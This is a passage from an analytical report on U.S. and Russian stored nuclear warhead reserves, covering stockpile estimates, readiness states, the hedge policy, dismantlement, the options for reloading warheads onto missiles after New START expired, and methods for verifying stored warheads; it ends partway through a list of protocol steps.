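The U.S. and Russian strategic reserves also differ in what they contain. Subtracting deployed warheads from the total for each part of the force leaves the United States with about 925 stored warheads for submarine missiles, 505 weapons for bombers and 400 warheads for ICBMs. For Russia, it leaves about 386 for bombers, 224 for submarines and 200 for ICBMs.

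### How reliable the estimates are

The American stockpile figure is the most reliable of these. NNSA's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) gives an official total of 3,748 warheads for September 2023, and the Federation of American Scientists had estimated 3,708.

The number of retired American warheads is less certain. NNSA said in July 2024 that approximately 2,000 were awaiting dismantlement. The Federation of American Scientists' *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency* compares this with the group's estimate of 1,336 and attributes the gap to unexpectedly slow dismantlement. Yet the group's estimate for January 2026 is only 1,342. To get from 2,000 to that number in a year and a half, technicians would have had to dismantle about 440 warheads a year, a rate they last exceeded in 2008. The American total may therefore be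 several hundred higher than 5,042.

There is much less evidence for Russia. In March 2026 U.S. Strategic Command said that Russia had approximately 4,600 warheads, with 2,600 for strategic forces and up to 2,000 for shorter-range ones. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) report in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that this was the first such figure the American government had disclosed in more than three decades. They could match the strategic number but revised their nonstrategic estimate to bring it closer to the official total, so the two nonstrategic figures are not independent evidence. They also warn that public estimates can rest on circular citation and that the American military tends to favour high ones.

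For several years before Strategic Command's statement, the American government estimated that Russia had between 1,000 and 2,000 nonstrategic warheads. The difference of 1,000 between the low and high estimates is larger than Russia's strategic reserve.

### Readiness levels and tritium

The active hedge, inactive hedge and inactive reserve are three of the six readiness states into which the U.S. Department of Defense sorts the American stockpile:

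| State | Name | Purpose and condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Active ready | On a missile, or available to load on an aircraft |
| 2 | Active hedge | Complete, but not on a missile or aircraft |
| 3 | Active logistics | Working stock that keeps the first two groups supplied; some are only partly assembled |
| 4 | Inactive hedge | Same purpose as the active hedge, without tritium |
| 5 | Inactive logistics | For testing and transport needs; some are partly taken apart |
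| 6 | Inactive reserve | Long-term insurance against technical faults, without tritium or design upgrades |

The first three states make up the active stockpile and the last three the inactive one. The main physical difference between them is tritium, which has a half-life of about 12.3 years. A sealed bottle loses roughly a quarter of its tritium in five years, so technicians have to replace the bottles in active warheads on a schedule.

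Tritium is scarce as well as short-lived. It has to be made in a nuclear reactor, and the defence website War on the Rocks puts the world's commercial supply at no more than 25 kg. When a warhead becomes inactive, its tritium goes back to a national store for use elsewhere.

NNSA publishes only the combined total of active and inactive warheads, so a reserve figure of 1,930 includes both warheads that a crew could mount as they are and others that need work first.

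Retired warheads are outside the stockpile, and NNSA describes them as not functional. But retirement doesn't always lead to destruction. According to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), the new B61-12 and B61-13 bombs reuse modified nuclear components from older B61 models. Kristensen and Korda also think about 340 W87 ICBM warheads may be in long-term storage outside the stockpile, for use in a new version.

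### What the hedge is for

The hedge began with the Clinton administration's 1994 Nuclear Posture Review, which planned for START II's lower ceilings but kept extra warheads, and room for them on missiles, so that the United States could deploy more again if Russian reform failed. The Bush administration's responsive force continued the idea.

In July 2010 General Kevin Chilton, then head of Strategic Command, testified that the nondeployed arsenal was sized to hedge against technical failures in the deployed force and against geopolitical change. (*Disarm Now, Ask Questions Later*, a Heritage Foundation critique of Obama's nuclear policy, quotes him.) He called the whole arsenal "exactly what is needed today".

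In June 2013 President Obama issued new guidance on nuclear weapons. A White House fact sheet, reposted by MilitarySpot, announced "an alternative approach to hedging against technical or geopolitical risk". The Pentagon was to size the reserve for technical risk, meaning the failure of one warhead type or delivery system at a time, and to rely on those same warheads if relations with another power worsened.

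A stored warhead has the same design faults as deployed warheads of its type, so the reserve has to contain other types that can replace them. If engineers found a defect in every W76, the most common American submarine warhead, the Navy would be at least 586 warheads short, because it has about 970 deployed on submarines and owns only 384 of its other type, the W88. The Air Force could make up 400 of those by putting stored W78s on its ICBMs, and the remaining 186 would have to come from stored bomber weapons. If the defect were in the W78 instead, those 400 stored warheads would be unusable.

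This makes even a purely technical hedge large enough to look threatening. The Arms Control Association's *Falling Short of Prague* noted after the 2013 guidance that the United States already had more warheads in the hedge than on delivery systems, and that the further cuts in deployed warheads that Obama had in mind would add to the hedge. From Moscow's perspective, a growing hedge could let the United States exceed New START's limits and gain an advantage in a crisis. The guidance appeared to be an attempt to shrink the hedge, but the Federation of American Scientists' *New Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Puts Obama’s Fingerprint on Nuclear Weapons Policy* noted that it still kept a large reserve.

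Later administrations also kept the hedge. The Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* listed hedging against an uncertain future among the basic roles of nuclear weapons. Soofer and Costlow (2022), in *An Introduction to the 2020 Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy*, went further, arguing that the ability to upload warheads can itself deter an adversary. A country that accepts this argument has a use for the reserve in ordinary times, not only as insurance, so it has less reason to give up stored warheads when the technical risk falls.

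The Biden administration said in its 2024 guidance that it might be necessary to change the size or composition of the American force. The Federation of American Scientists (2025) reported that the debate had moved towards ways of deploying more of the stored warheads. Even so, several hundred of the 1,930 stored warheads are due for retirement before 2030.

### Storage in place of production

The United States depends on stored warheads partly because it can no longer make new ones in large numbers. NNSA's *The U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* says that the country's nuclear weapons infrastructure has "atrophied since the Cold War".

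The best-known shortage is in pits, the plutonium cores of warheads. Congress required NNSA to be able to make at least 80 a year by 2030, 30 at Los Alamos in New Mexico and 50 at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. NNSA told Congress in 2021 that it would miss the target. Expected completion at Savannah River has slipped to between 2032 and 2035, and in September 2024 a federal judge ruled that the government had not properly studied the environmental effects of using two sites. A new study is due around May 2027. Kristensen and colleagues record one success, NNSA's October 2024 announcement that Los Alamos had completed the first production pit for the W87-1, the planned replacement for the W78.

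Even at 80 pits a year, the United States would need about 23 years to make one for each of the roughly 1,830 strategic warheads it has in storage. Production could replace the hedge only if the country decided it needed a much smaller one, or if it reused some of the roughly 20,000 old pits at Pantex. Other materials and parts also constrain production. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a think tank that favours a larger production capacity, wants faster work on plants for uranium, lithium and tritium, and more capacity for nonnuclear parts.

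Russia seems to have relied more on production. Colin Powell told the Senate in 2002 that Russia was still making warheads, and Western analysts generally believe that its plants kept replacing old warheads with new ones, partly because Soviet designs had shorter service lives. A country that can do this needs fewer spares against a technical fault. Russia's smaller strategic reserve may reflect this, but it could also be smaller because Russia has fewer empty warhead places to fill. Its ICBMs carry about 892 of the 1,092 warheads assigned to them, while American ICBMs carry 400 of 800. Russia had also retired many large missiles when it was short of money. Reliable public figures on Russian warhead production, which would help separate these causes, are hard to find.

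Russia doesn't rely on production for all the warheads it stores. Many of its nonstrategic warheads are decades old, and Kristensen and colleagues say it is highly uncertain how many are still active.

The difference between the two countries complicates any bargain over reserves. If both destroyed their stored strategic warheads, the United States would lose more than twice as many as Russia, and Russia could probably rebuild sooner.

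### Sixty-nine warheads in 2023

The United States now dismantles far fewer warheads than it did in the mid-1990s. NNSA lists 1,369 dismantled in 1994 and 1,393 in 1995. The number was below 400 in every year after 1998 except 2007 and 2008. It fell to 184 in 2020, 122 in 2022 and 69 in 2023, the lowest in the 30 years listed.

The Department of Energy, which includes NNSA, cites many possible causes for the low number of dismantlements, including the complexity of the weapons, staffing, equipment and policy. The pandemic also caused some delay. But the department reported that Pantex had exceeded its dismantlement goals for 2023. If so, the number was low mostly because few dismantlements were planned. Pantex also assembles and refurbishes the warheads that the military is keeping, and the Federation of American Scientists concludes that dismantlement has become a lower priority.

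Dismantling the 2,000 warheads NNSA reported would take 29 years at a rate of 69 a year. Russia publishes no comparable figures. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it dismantles 50 to 200 retired warheads a year, a rate at which it would take five to 20 years to dismantle all 1,020.

Some retired warheads may never be dismantled. No treaty limits Britain's warheads, but in 2010 Britain promised to reduce its stockpile to no more than 180. In 2021 it raised that ceiling to 260. Kristensen and Korda think the stockpile stayed at about 225 throughout, and they expect Britain to return to service some warheads that it had retired but not yet dismantled.

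### Whether the counting rules caused the reserves

One explanation for the reserves is that the treaties encouraged them. A warhead in storage counted as zero, exactly like a dismantled one, and storing it was cheaper and easier to reverse. If that incentive had decided the outcome, the American stockpile should have stayed about level while the deployed force shrank. NNSA's figures for September of each year allow a rough test:

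| Period | Strategic treaties in force | Stockpile at start | Stockpile at end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989–1994 | None | 22,217 | 10,979 | −51% |
| 1994–2001 | START I | 10,979 | 10,526 | −4% |
| 2001–2009 | START I, and the Moscow Treaty from 2003 | 10,526 | 5,113 | −51% |
| 2009–2018 | START I to December 2009, New START from 2011 | 5,113 | 3,785 | −26% |
| 2018–2023 | New START, with its ceilings in effect | 3,785 | 3,748 | −1% |

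The years from 1994 to 2001 fit the explanation well. The United States was reducing its START I count to 6,000, but its stockpile fell by only 453 warheads. A dismantlement backlog at Pantex can't account for the small drop, because officials can retire a warhead on paper before anyone takes it apart.

The incentive to store warheads does not explain what happened from 2001 to 2009. The United States cut its stockpile by more than half, including 2,144 warheads in the year to September 2007, and its reserve fell from about 5,000 warheads to about 2,500, though no treaty required these cuts. The incentive should have been strongest under the Moscow Treaty, which had the loosest rules of any of these agreements.

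The same thing happened on a smaller scale under New START. The United States declared 1,800 warheads in early 2011 and 1,420 in September 2022, a drop of 380. Its stockpile fell by 1,129 between September 2011 and September 2022, so most of the stockpile reduction came from warheads the treaty didn't count. The Federation of American Scientists says New START contributed indirectly by lowering the number of warheads the military needed, but it attributes the largest cuts since 2007 to changes in presidential guidance, strategy and modernization plans.

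The largest reductions also came from presidential decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency* finds that most of the reduction in the stockpile since the Cold War came under George H. W. Bush and George W. Bush. The elder Bush withdrew most American nonstrategic weapons in 1991 without a treaty, and the stockpile shrank by 5,300 warheads in the year to September 1992.

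More fundamentally, the rules can't explain why the stockpile fell by half in some periods and hardly at all in others, because all of the strategic treaties left stored warheads uncounted. Countries outside the treaties also keep warheads in storage. Britain kept its surplus, and China stores about 586 of its 620 warheads. Russia stores all its nonstrategic warheads, although deploying them would not count against any limit. But most of these cases show only that governments have other reasons not to deploy warheads, such as safety and central control. The British case is more relevant because Britain had said it would cut its stockpile and then did not.

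The counting rules probably affected missiles more than warheads. Russia's rejected 2002 proposal would have counted every missile as carrying a full load. The United States could still have stored the warheads it removed, but many would have had no missile to go back on. Counting actual loads therefore did much to make the reserve usable, though it had little effect on the reserve's size.

A second explanation is that the United States kept the reserve and designed the counting rule because it wanted flexibility. The timing supports this, since the United States chose to keep a hedge in 1994, when START I still counted most missiles as fully loaded. The same 2001 review produced both the responsive force and the definition of "operationally deployed," so American officials designed the rule to suit a reserve they already meant to keep.

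A wish for flexibility is compatible with a reserve of almost any size, so it doesn't explain why 5,000 stored warheads seemed necessary in 2003 and half as many were enough in 2009. To explain the difference, one would need to know the more detailed judgments behind the hedge about how many warheads might fail together and how likely a new confrontation with Russia was.

Third, the hedge may have made deeper cuts in deployed weapons acceptable to people who would otherwise have opposed them. Chilton's testimony fits this. While the Senate was considering New START, he defended the size of the arsenal partly by pointing to the nondeployed warheads. Powell had used a similar argument for the Moscow Treaty. If they were right, a treaty that also required destroying reserves might have left more warheads deployed.

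This claim is hard to test, because nobody knows how the generals and senators would have responded to a treaty without a hedge. But in the 2000s the United States reached 2,200 deployed warheads more than three years early while giving up about half of its reserve. The deployed cuts therefore required a much smaller hedge, if any, than the one the country had when it signed the treaty.

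## Returning stored warheads to missiles after New START expired

Since New START expired on 5 February 2026, no treaty has prevented the United States or Russia from putting stored warheads back on any missile or bomber with room for them. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that both countries' deployed arsenals could nearly double if they loaded every warhead they could, though it considers this highly unlikely. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox 2026), a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, puts the maximum at about 3,500 deployed strategic warheads for the United States, up from 1,770, and 2,832 for Russia, up from 1,718. Knox took her warhead numbers from the Federation, so the two estimates are not independent.

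### How many warheads each side could add

The first table covers American forces. Its figure for reopened submarine tubes comes from an older analysis, the Federation of American Scientists' *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double* (2023).

| American force | Warheads that could be added | Work required | Time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Knox: 480 | Truck weapons from a central depot to bomber bases, then load the aircraft | Days or weeks | Number of weapons; risk of accidents and attacks |
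| Submarine missiles | Federation of American Scientists: 800–900 in theory, 400–500 more realistically; Knox: 950 | Bring each submarine into port and add warheads to its missiles | About six months | Port schedules; targeting flexibility |
| Reopened submarine tubes | Federation of American Scientists, 2023: up to 448, on 56 missiles | Restore the hatches and other parts, then load missiles | Several months to years | Spare missiles and warheads |
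| ICBMs | Federation of American Scientists and Knox: up to 400 | Add warheads silo by silo, refit some missiles, refill 50 empty silos | Several years | Crews, parts and money |

The Russian estimates are less certain:

| Russian force | Warheads that could be added | Work required | Time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Knox: 386 | Load weapons kept at the bases and bring more from depots | Hours or days for the first aircraft, weeks for the whole force | Number of working bombers |
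| Submarine missiles | Federation of American Scientists: 200–300; Knox: 352 | Bring each submarine into port and add warheads | Months | Stored warheads; targeting flexibility |
| ICBMs | Federation of American Scientists: about 400; Knox: 376 | Change the load on each missile | Several years | Stored warheads; crews and money |

Two rows in the American table draw on the same stored warheads, so the rows cannot be added together. The United States has about 925 warheads in storage for submarine missiles. If the Navy had 240 missiles in service and loaded eight warheads on each, it would need 950 more warheads than it deploys now, so the existing missiles could carry the whole stock. Reopening 56 tubes would then let the Navy deploy more missiles but hardly any more warheads.

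The reopened tubes would be more useful for limiting the number of warheads on each missile. If the Navy deployed all of its roughly 1,895 submarine warheads on 240 missiles, each missile would carry an average of 7.9. On 296 missiles, the average would be 6.4.

The stock of warheads also limits the ICBM force. About half of the 400 deployed Minuteman IIIs carry the W78, which fits three to a missile, and the rest carry the W87, which fits only one. Fully loaded, they would hold about 800 warheads (600 W78s and 200 W87s). In 2023 the Federation of American Scientists gave a maximum of 950, which matches the total if the 50 empty silos also held missiles with three warheads each. But the United States has only about 800 warheads assigned to ICBMs, so the lower figure, which the Federation now uses, is more realistic. The Federation has also raised its estimate of how long reloading would take,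 from months to several years.

Knox estimates that 300 of about 780 bomber weapons are at bomber bases and that most of the others are at an underground complex in Albuquerque, New Mexico. The Air Force could truck the stored weapons to the bases within weeks. For bombers, this first step would have been legal even under New START.

The Air Force could also restore nuclear capability to the 30 of its 76 B-52s that can carry only conventional weapons. According to *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico*, a report in the Italian newspaper il Giornale, this takes fairly modest work on wiring, connection boxes and the switches for nuclear codes. But the 33 B-52s that the United States counted as deployed in 2022 already had room for 660 cruise missiles, and Knox estimates that only 500 exist. Converting the 30 conventional bombers would spread the same missiles over more aircraft.

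### How much Russia has in store

The Federation's newest figures suggest that Russia has fewer warheads to upload than the table implies. Kristensen and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that Russia could increase its deployed force by up to 60%, repeating a figure from the group's 2023 work. They now estimate that Russia has about 810 strategic warheads in storage and 1,796 deployed, so uploading every stored warhead would increase the deployed force by only about 45%.

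The difference is largest for ICBMs. General Anthony Cotton, then head of U.S. Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that Russia's 310 ICBMs could carry up to 1,200 warheads. They now carry about 892, so they have room for roughly 300 more. But Kristensen and colleagues' totals leave only about 200 stored warheads to add, half the number the Federation estimated in February.

Knox reports that some analysts think Russia could upload thousands more warheads than these estimates allow, because it is secretive and may be able to produce new ones quickly. This is hard to reconcile with Strategic Command's figure of about 2,600 warheads for all of Russia's strategic forces, which leaves about 800 after subtracting those deployed. To add thousands, Russia would have to build new warheads, adapt ones meant for shorter-range weapons or return retired ones to service, all of which would take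 longer than loading those 800.

### Why neither side is likely to load everything

A missile launches all its warheads together, so a submarine whose missiles each carry eight cannot attack with fewer than eight warheads. The Federation of American Scientists expects war planners to avoid this, so it gives 400 to 500 as the realistic number of extra warheads. Adding them to the 220 missiles that the Navy had deployed in 2022 would raise the average load from about 4.4 warheads per missile to between 6.2 and 6.7. A submarine with 130 warheads could then carry eight on each of 15 missiles and two on each of the other five, which would still allow an attack with only two warheads.

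Submarines also have to return to port before anyone can add warheads. The Navy's deployed missiles fill the equivalent of 11 submarines, and it loads them at two bases, Kings Bay in Georgia and Bangor in Washington state. To finish in six months, each base would have to reload about one submarine a month while keeping up the normal patrol schedule. In April 2026, Vice Admiral Johnny Wolfe, who ran the Navy's missile programmes, told a House subcommittee that the bases' facilities were reaching the age at which they need major reinvestment, and he asked for money to remove bottlenecks and build surge capacity (Wolfe, 2026, *FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*). Spending in fiscal year 2026 had already increased the number of missiles the facilities could process.

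The reopened tubes need missiles as well as warheads, and those missiles have to come from the existing stock. Wolfe told the subcommittee that building more of the current Trident was "not practical" because parts are obsolete and the supplier base is weak. The Navy will not deploy the next version until 2039. Until then, the same stock also has to supply the present submarines, flight tests and the first eight of the new Columbia-class submarines, which the Navy will start loading in the 2030 fiscal year.

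The ICBM force has the worst shortage of people and parts. The War Zone, a defence website, reports that at least some of the deployed Minutemen would need new payload buses, the platforms that hold and release several warheads. One reason may be that START I required the Air Force to replace the old platforms when it removed warheads from Minutemen. Crews would have to work on silos across five states. They also have to maintain the missile well beyond its planned life, because its replacement, the Sentinel, is late. ExchangeMonitor's *Sentinel delays keep pressure on aging Minuteman III, STRATCOM says* (2026) reports that Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2026 that testing had to be balanced against the realities of an ageing system.

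Adding warheads to ICBMs would also make their silos, whose locations an enemy knows, more attractive targets. If an enemy needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo, those two would destroy one American warhead when the missile inside carries one, but three when it carries three. Knox argues that heavier loads would give an enemy more reason to strike first and put more pressure on an American president to launch on warning of an attack. She considers adding warheads to ICBMs the most dangerous of the American options. It is also the slowest, so it seems the least useful response to a sudden crisis.

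Bombers avoid most of these problems, but they have been off nuclear alert since 1992, and loading live weapons onto them would expose the weapons to accidents and terrorist attacks. Moving bombs to the bases without loading them would tie up the bombers less and carry less risk, but an outside observer might have trouble telling it from preparation for an attack.

### Putin's offer and the American refusal

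In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's numerical limits for one year after it expired, if the United States did the same and took no steps that upset the balance of deterrence. He did not offer to restore verification. His foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said no negotiations were necessary and the United States only had to state that it would not exceed the limits.

Donald Trump told a reporter that the proposal "sounds like a good idea to me", but according to the Federation of American Scientists, he apparently did not respond formally before the treaty expired. On 5 February the news site Axios reported that negotiators had met overnight and that the two countries might still agree to observe the limits, but neither president had approved this.

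Trump then rejected the offer. He called New START "badly negotiated", said that Russia was violating it, and asked for a modernized treaty instead. *No Extension of the New START Treaty* (Schneider, 2026), an article that supports Trump's decision, quotes his statement. Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw also rejected the offer and called New START a "bad deal". Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied that the expiry meant the United States was starting an arms race.

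Knox had urged Washington to accept. She saw the new offer as a retreat from Russia's position in 2023, when it tied arms control to the war in Ukraine. Accepting would have done little to weaken the United States militarily, since it would have kept its reserve and could not have uploaded much of its ICBM force within a year anyway. The strongest objection was the lack of inspections. Without them, American intelligence could have detected a large Russian upload but not a small one, as the State Department's doubts about a few Russian warheads in 2023 and 2024 had shown.

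The offer would also have tied American warhead numbers to Russia's for a year while China's arsenal grew, but that matters only if the United States had planned to add warheads during that year.

### What changed by October 2026

Moscow has said it intends to stay within the old limits for now and will consider in 2027 whether to continue. Kristensen and colleagues think it has stayed within them. But their estimates of 892 warheads on ICBMs and 704 on submarine missiles add up to 1,596, which is 46 over the limit of 1,550 before counting any bombers. The excess is small enough that it could come from errors in the estimates or from counting the warheads of a submarine under repair. Russia has published no figures since September 2022, so outsiders cannot resolve the discrepancy.

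Russia has been slow to deploy new missiles. On 12 May 2026 it announced a successful test of the Sarmat, a heavy ICBM meant to replace the SS-18. This was the Sarmat's first known successful test since April 2022. Russia had planned to introduce the missile in 2018. Any quick Russian expansion would therefore have to rely mainly on missiles already in service.

The United States started preparing before the treaty ended. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to convert the closed submarine tubes, with work to begin after 1 March 2026, when the treaty would no longer apply. That is about $1.1 million per tube if the money covered all 56. The Federation of American Scientists expected significant opposition within the government and thought the work would take at least several months.

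Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported on 10 February that the Navy had begun putting more "ICBMs" onto some submarines. Submarines carry SLBMs, and it is unclear whether the report meant more missiles in reopened tubes or more warheads on each missile. Reopened tubes are very unlikely, because New START had expired only five days earlier and Congress's money was for work after 1 March. A submarine already in port could have received extra warheads in that time, but later official statements do not confirm this.

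Three days later, the Russian news agency Interfax reported a statement that Air Force Global Strike Command had given to The War Zone, in *Командование глобального удара США готово при необходимости усилить ядерный потенциал*. The command, which runs the ICBMs and bombers, said it had the equipment and training to put several warheads on the Minuteman III and make every B-52 nuclear-capable if the president ordered it. It refused to discuss where its forces were deployed. According to Interfax, a spokesman added that the government had not presented specific plans to enlarge the arsenal.

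The statement was not new policy. Before the treaty expired, General Thomas Bussiere had already said "we are ready and prepared to execute" such an order, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Ready to Deploy More Nukes Once Arms Control Treaty Ends*. He spoke only for the Air Force, but the Semafor claim concerned the Navy.

Defense Daily's *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says* reported that on 3 March the Air Force launched a Minuteman III from Vandenberg in California with two unarmed reentry vehicles. The test showed that the Air Force could still use the missile with more than one warhead. It did not change what the 400 missiles in operational silos carried, and New START would not have counted the two test vehicles.

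In April, officials were still reviewing nuclear strategy. Assistant Secretary Robert Kadlec told senators that Correll and Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, were leading the review together (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Energy's Atomic Energy Defense Activities*, 2026). A large upload would more naturally follow such a review than precede it.

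Wolfe testified in April that the submarines carried approximately 70% of the country's deployed warheads. They carried 981 of 1,420, or 69%, in September 2022, according to treaty data reproduced by the Congressional Research Service. If the Navy had since added 400 warheads and the Air Force none, the share would have been about 76%. The testimony therefore suggests that the Navy had not carried out a large upload by April. It does not rule out a few dozen extra warheads, and the Navy may simply have repeated a figure from earlier years.

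The latest public information on the tubes comes from *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (Howard, 2026), an October 2026 article by a serving naval officer in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine. It states that 20 of the 24 tubes on each Ohio-class submarine remain operational. If so, the Navy had not returned any of the closed tubes to service eight months after New START expired.

By then, enough time had also passed for the Navy to carry out the six-month submarine upload that Knox describes. Both governments published the number of warheads they deployed under New START, but neither does now, so a partial upload could remain secret for some time.

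### The argument over whether to upload

The case for uploading starts with China, because the United States planned its New START force on the assumption that Russia was the only other large nuclear power. U.S. guidance from 2024 directs the military to deter Russia, China and North Korea at the same time. In late 2023, a bipartisan commission created by Congress recommended a broad range of options for expanding the force. Pranay Vaddi, a senior official in the Biden White House, said in June 2024 that the country might need to deploy more weapons in the coming years if its rivals' arsenals kept growing.

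For the next few years, the United States can add many deployed warheads only by uploading stored ones. David Beck, a senior NNSA official, told the Senate in April 2026 that the agency aimed to make 100 plutonium pits over three years. Uploading stored submarine and ICBM warheads could, in theory, add more than 1,000 warheads in about the same time.

Submarine capacity will also shrink, from the 280 missile tubes in use today to 192 on the 12 planned Columbia-class submarines, which have 16 each. Howard describes this as a 43% cut, measured from the Ohio class's original 336 tubes, and calls for more submarines. Even with eight warheads on every missile, the new fleet could carry 1,536, about 360 fewer than the Navy's present stock. Part of any upload to the Ohio class would therefore be temporary unless the Navy builds more submarines.

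Whether China's nuclear growth creates a need for more American warheads depends on what the warheads are for. In 2012 the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence concluded that even a Russian force well above New START's limits would have "little to no effect" on American ability to retaliate, mainly because submarines at sea would survive. The Federation of American Scientists argues that this is still true. The present force seems large enough to retaliate after any attack. If it must also be able to destroy Russian and Chinese missiles in their silos, each new Chinese silo adds a target and raises the number of warheads required. The 2012 study considered only Russia, and its conclusion about retaliation does not show how many warheads would be needed to attack silos.

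Critics of uploading expect Russia to respond. Putin's offer depended on American restraint, so a visible American upload would remove Russia's stated reason to stay within the limits. Russia could then add several hundred warheads, leaving each country with hundreds more aimed at it. Knox points out that both countries planned their current modernization programmes around New START's limits. Each country can begin to exceed those limits cheaply because the warheads already exist. Without the reserve, the treaty's expiry would have made little difference for years, since the United States produces pits so slowly.

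The United States would begin such a race with more than twice as many stored strategic warheads as Russia, but Knox warns that it could use up this advantage within a few years. Further growth would then require new pits and other parts, such as aeroshells, which protect warheads as they reenter the atmosphere. According to Wolfe, the Navy has not delivered a complete new aeroshell since the 1980s.

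Russia may be better placed to keep adding warheads. Knox cites a 2019 American intelligence statement that Russia could "process thousands of warheads annually". This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because processing can include dismantling or refurbishing old warheads, and the war in Ukraine may have reduced Russia's capacity since then.

The idea of an arms race fits Russia better than China. China began its buildup while New START still limited American and Russian forces, so American restraint is unlikely to stop it. An American upload could still lead China to build more, and the Federation thinks it would make China less willing to accept limits.

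A limited submarine upload would be easier to reverse than new production, since the Navy could remove the warheads over the following months. Russia would have difficulty confirming their removal because the two countries stopped inspecting each other's missiles in March 2020 and never resumed.

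## Why stored warheads are hard to verify

New START's inspectors could use neutron detectors to check that an object declared non-nuclear was not a nuclear weapon. They never had to confirm that an object was a real warhead, because the treaty counted every reentry vehicle on a deployed missile as one. That rule cannot be used for warheads stored apart from missiles. To count stored warheads, inspectors would have to find them, confirm what they are without learning how they work, and make sure that the owner has no others elsewhere. They would also need access to some of the owner's most closely guarded buildings.

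### What satellites can see

Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper, that past treaties relied on each deployed weapon belonging to a silo, submarine or bomber, which is easy to account for. But a stored warhead fits in a container on a truck and is usually kept indoors.

Satellites can find the storage sites. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig, 2023) counts 12 national storage sites in Russia and about 35 smaller ones at or near bases, and notes that such sites are easy to recognise. But satellite images show only how many bunkers a site has, not how many warheads are in them. American bombs in Europe are stored in vaults under the floors of aircraft shelters. Each vault holds up to four bombs, and a shelter looks the same from above whether its vault is full or empty.

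Counting launchers is not a reliable way to work out how many shorter-range nuclear warheads a country has. According to Kristensen and colleagues, nearly every Russian launcher for nonstrategic nuclear warheads can also fire conventional weapons, so assuming one warhead per launcher would probably give too high a total.

A warhead's radiation can reveal it, but only at close range. In July 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences tested detectors on the Soviet cruiser Slava in the Black Sea. The Americans placed a gamma-ray detector on the launch tube of a nuclear-armed cruise missile and detected uranium-235 and plutonium. A Soviet team detected the warhead from tens of metres away with neutron counters in a helicopter. That range is much too short for a satellite, and a thick bunker roof would shorten it further. The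 gamma-ray readings also contained information about the warhead's materials that governments normally keep secret.

### Recognising a warhead without learning its design

Authentication means accepting an object that is a nuclear weapon and rejecting one that isn't. Inspectors must do this without learning the amount or isotopic composition of the material inside. According to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026), many experts argue that Articles I and II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibit a state from disclosing such details. Governments also fear that disclosure would weaken their deterrent. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) adds that details such as miniaturization techniques could help another country or a terrorist group develop a weapon.

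Inspectors could check attributes, which are unclassified properties that both sides agree a warhead must have, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. But the owner knows what will pass. If the minimum were 2 kg, the owner could put 2 kg of plutonium in a container, present it as a warhead and keep the real one.

Inspectors could instead use a template, comparing each object with a reference warhead they already accept as genuine. This makes cheating harder because a fake has to match the whole object, and it can also distinguish one type of warhead from another. But the comparison uses much more secret information, and it is worthless if the reference is a fake.

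Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency pursued the Trilateral Initiative from 1996 to 2002. According to Glaser and colleagues, its system checked three attributes: the presence of plutonium, a minimum mass and an isotopic mix within set limits. The three parties never put the system into regular use. It would have shown that a container held weapons plutonium, but not whether the plutonium was still in a working warhead.

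Both methods usually need an information barrier, a device that collects secret data but shows only a green or red light. Both sides have to trust the device, but Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains that an inspector could use it to siphon off data and an owner could rig it to pass a harmless object as a warhead.

The owner's safety check of the inspection equipment is an opportunity to cheat. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) notes that the owner may examine the equipment closely without the inspector present. New START's equipment checks were fairly limited because its measurements were limited, and a treaty covering warheads directly would need stricter checks.

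Britain and Norway began working on this problem together in 2007. Their experts jointly designed an information barrier so that both sides would understand how it worked. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played a nuclear state dismantling a weapon, using a cobalt-60 source in place of the weapon, and British experts played inspectors from a non-nuclear state. The two countries showed that a nuclear and a non-nuclear state could develop an information barrier without sharing weapons secrets. But a cobalt source is much simpler to measure than a warhead, and its owner has much less reason to cheat.

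### The zero-knowledge method

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to compare two warheads without measuring anything secret. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a method from cryptography for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Their 2012 paper explains the principle with marbles. Alice has two bags with the same number of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same secret number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob checks that nine pairs of his choice match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the totals. If they are equal, the bags almost certainly held the same number, but Bob can't work out that number because he doesn't know how many marbles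 were already in the buckets.

For warheads, a beam of neutrons replaces the marbles. The neutrons pass through the object and form an image like an X-ray. The detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. No electronics are involved in recording the image, so there is less to hack. The procedure has six steps:

1. The two sides agree on a reference warhead and on the number of bubbles each detector should show at the end.
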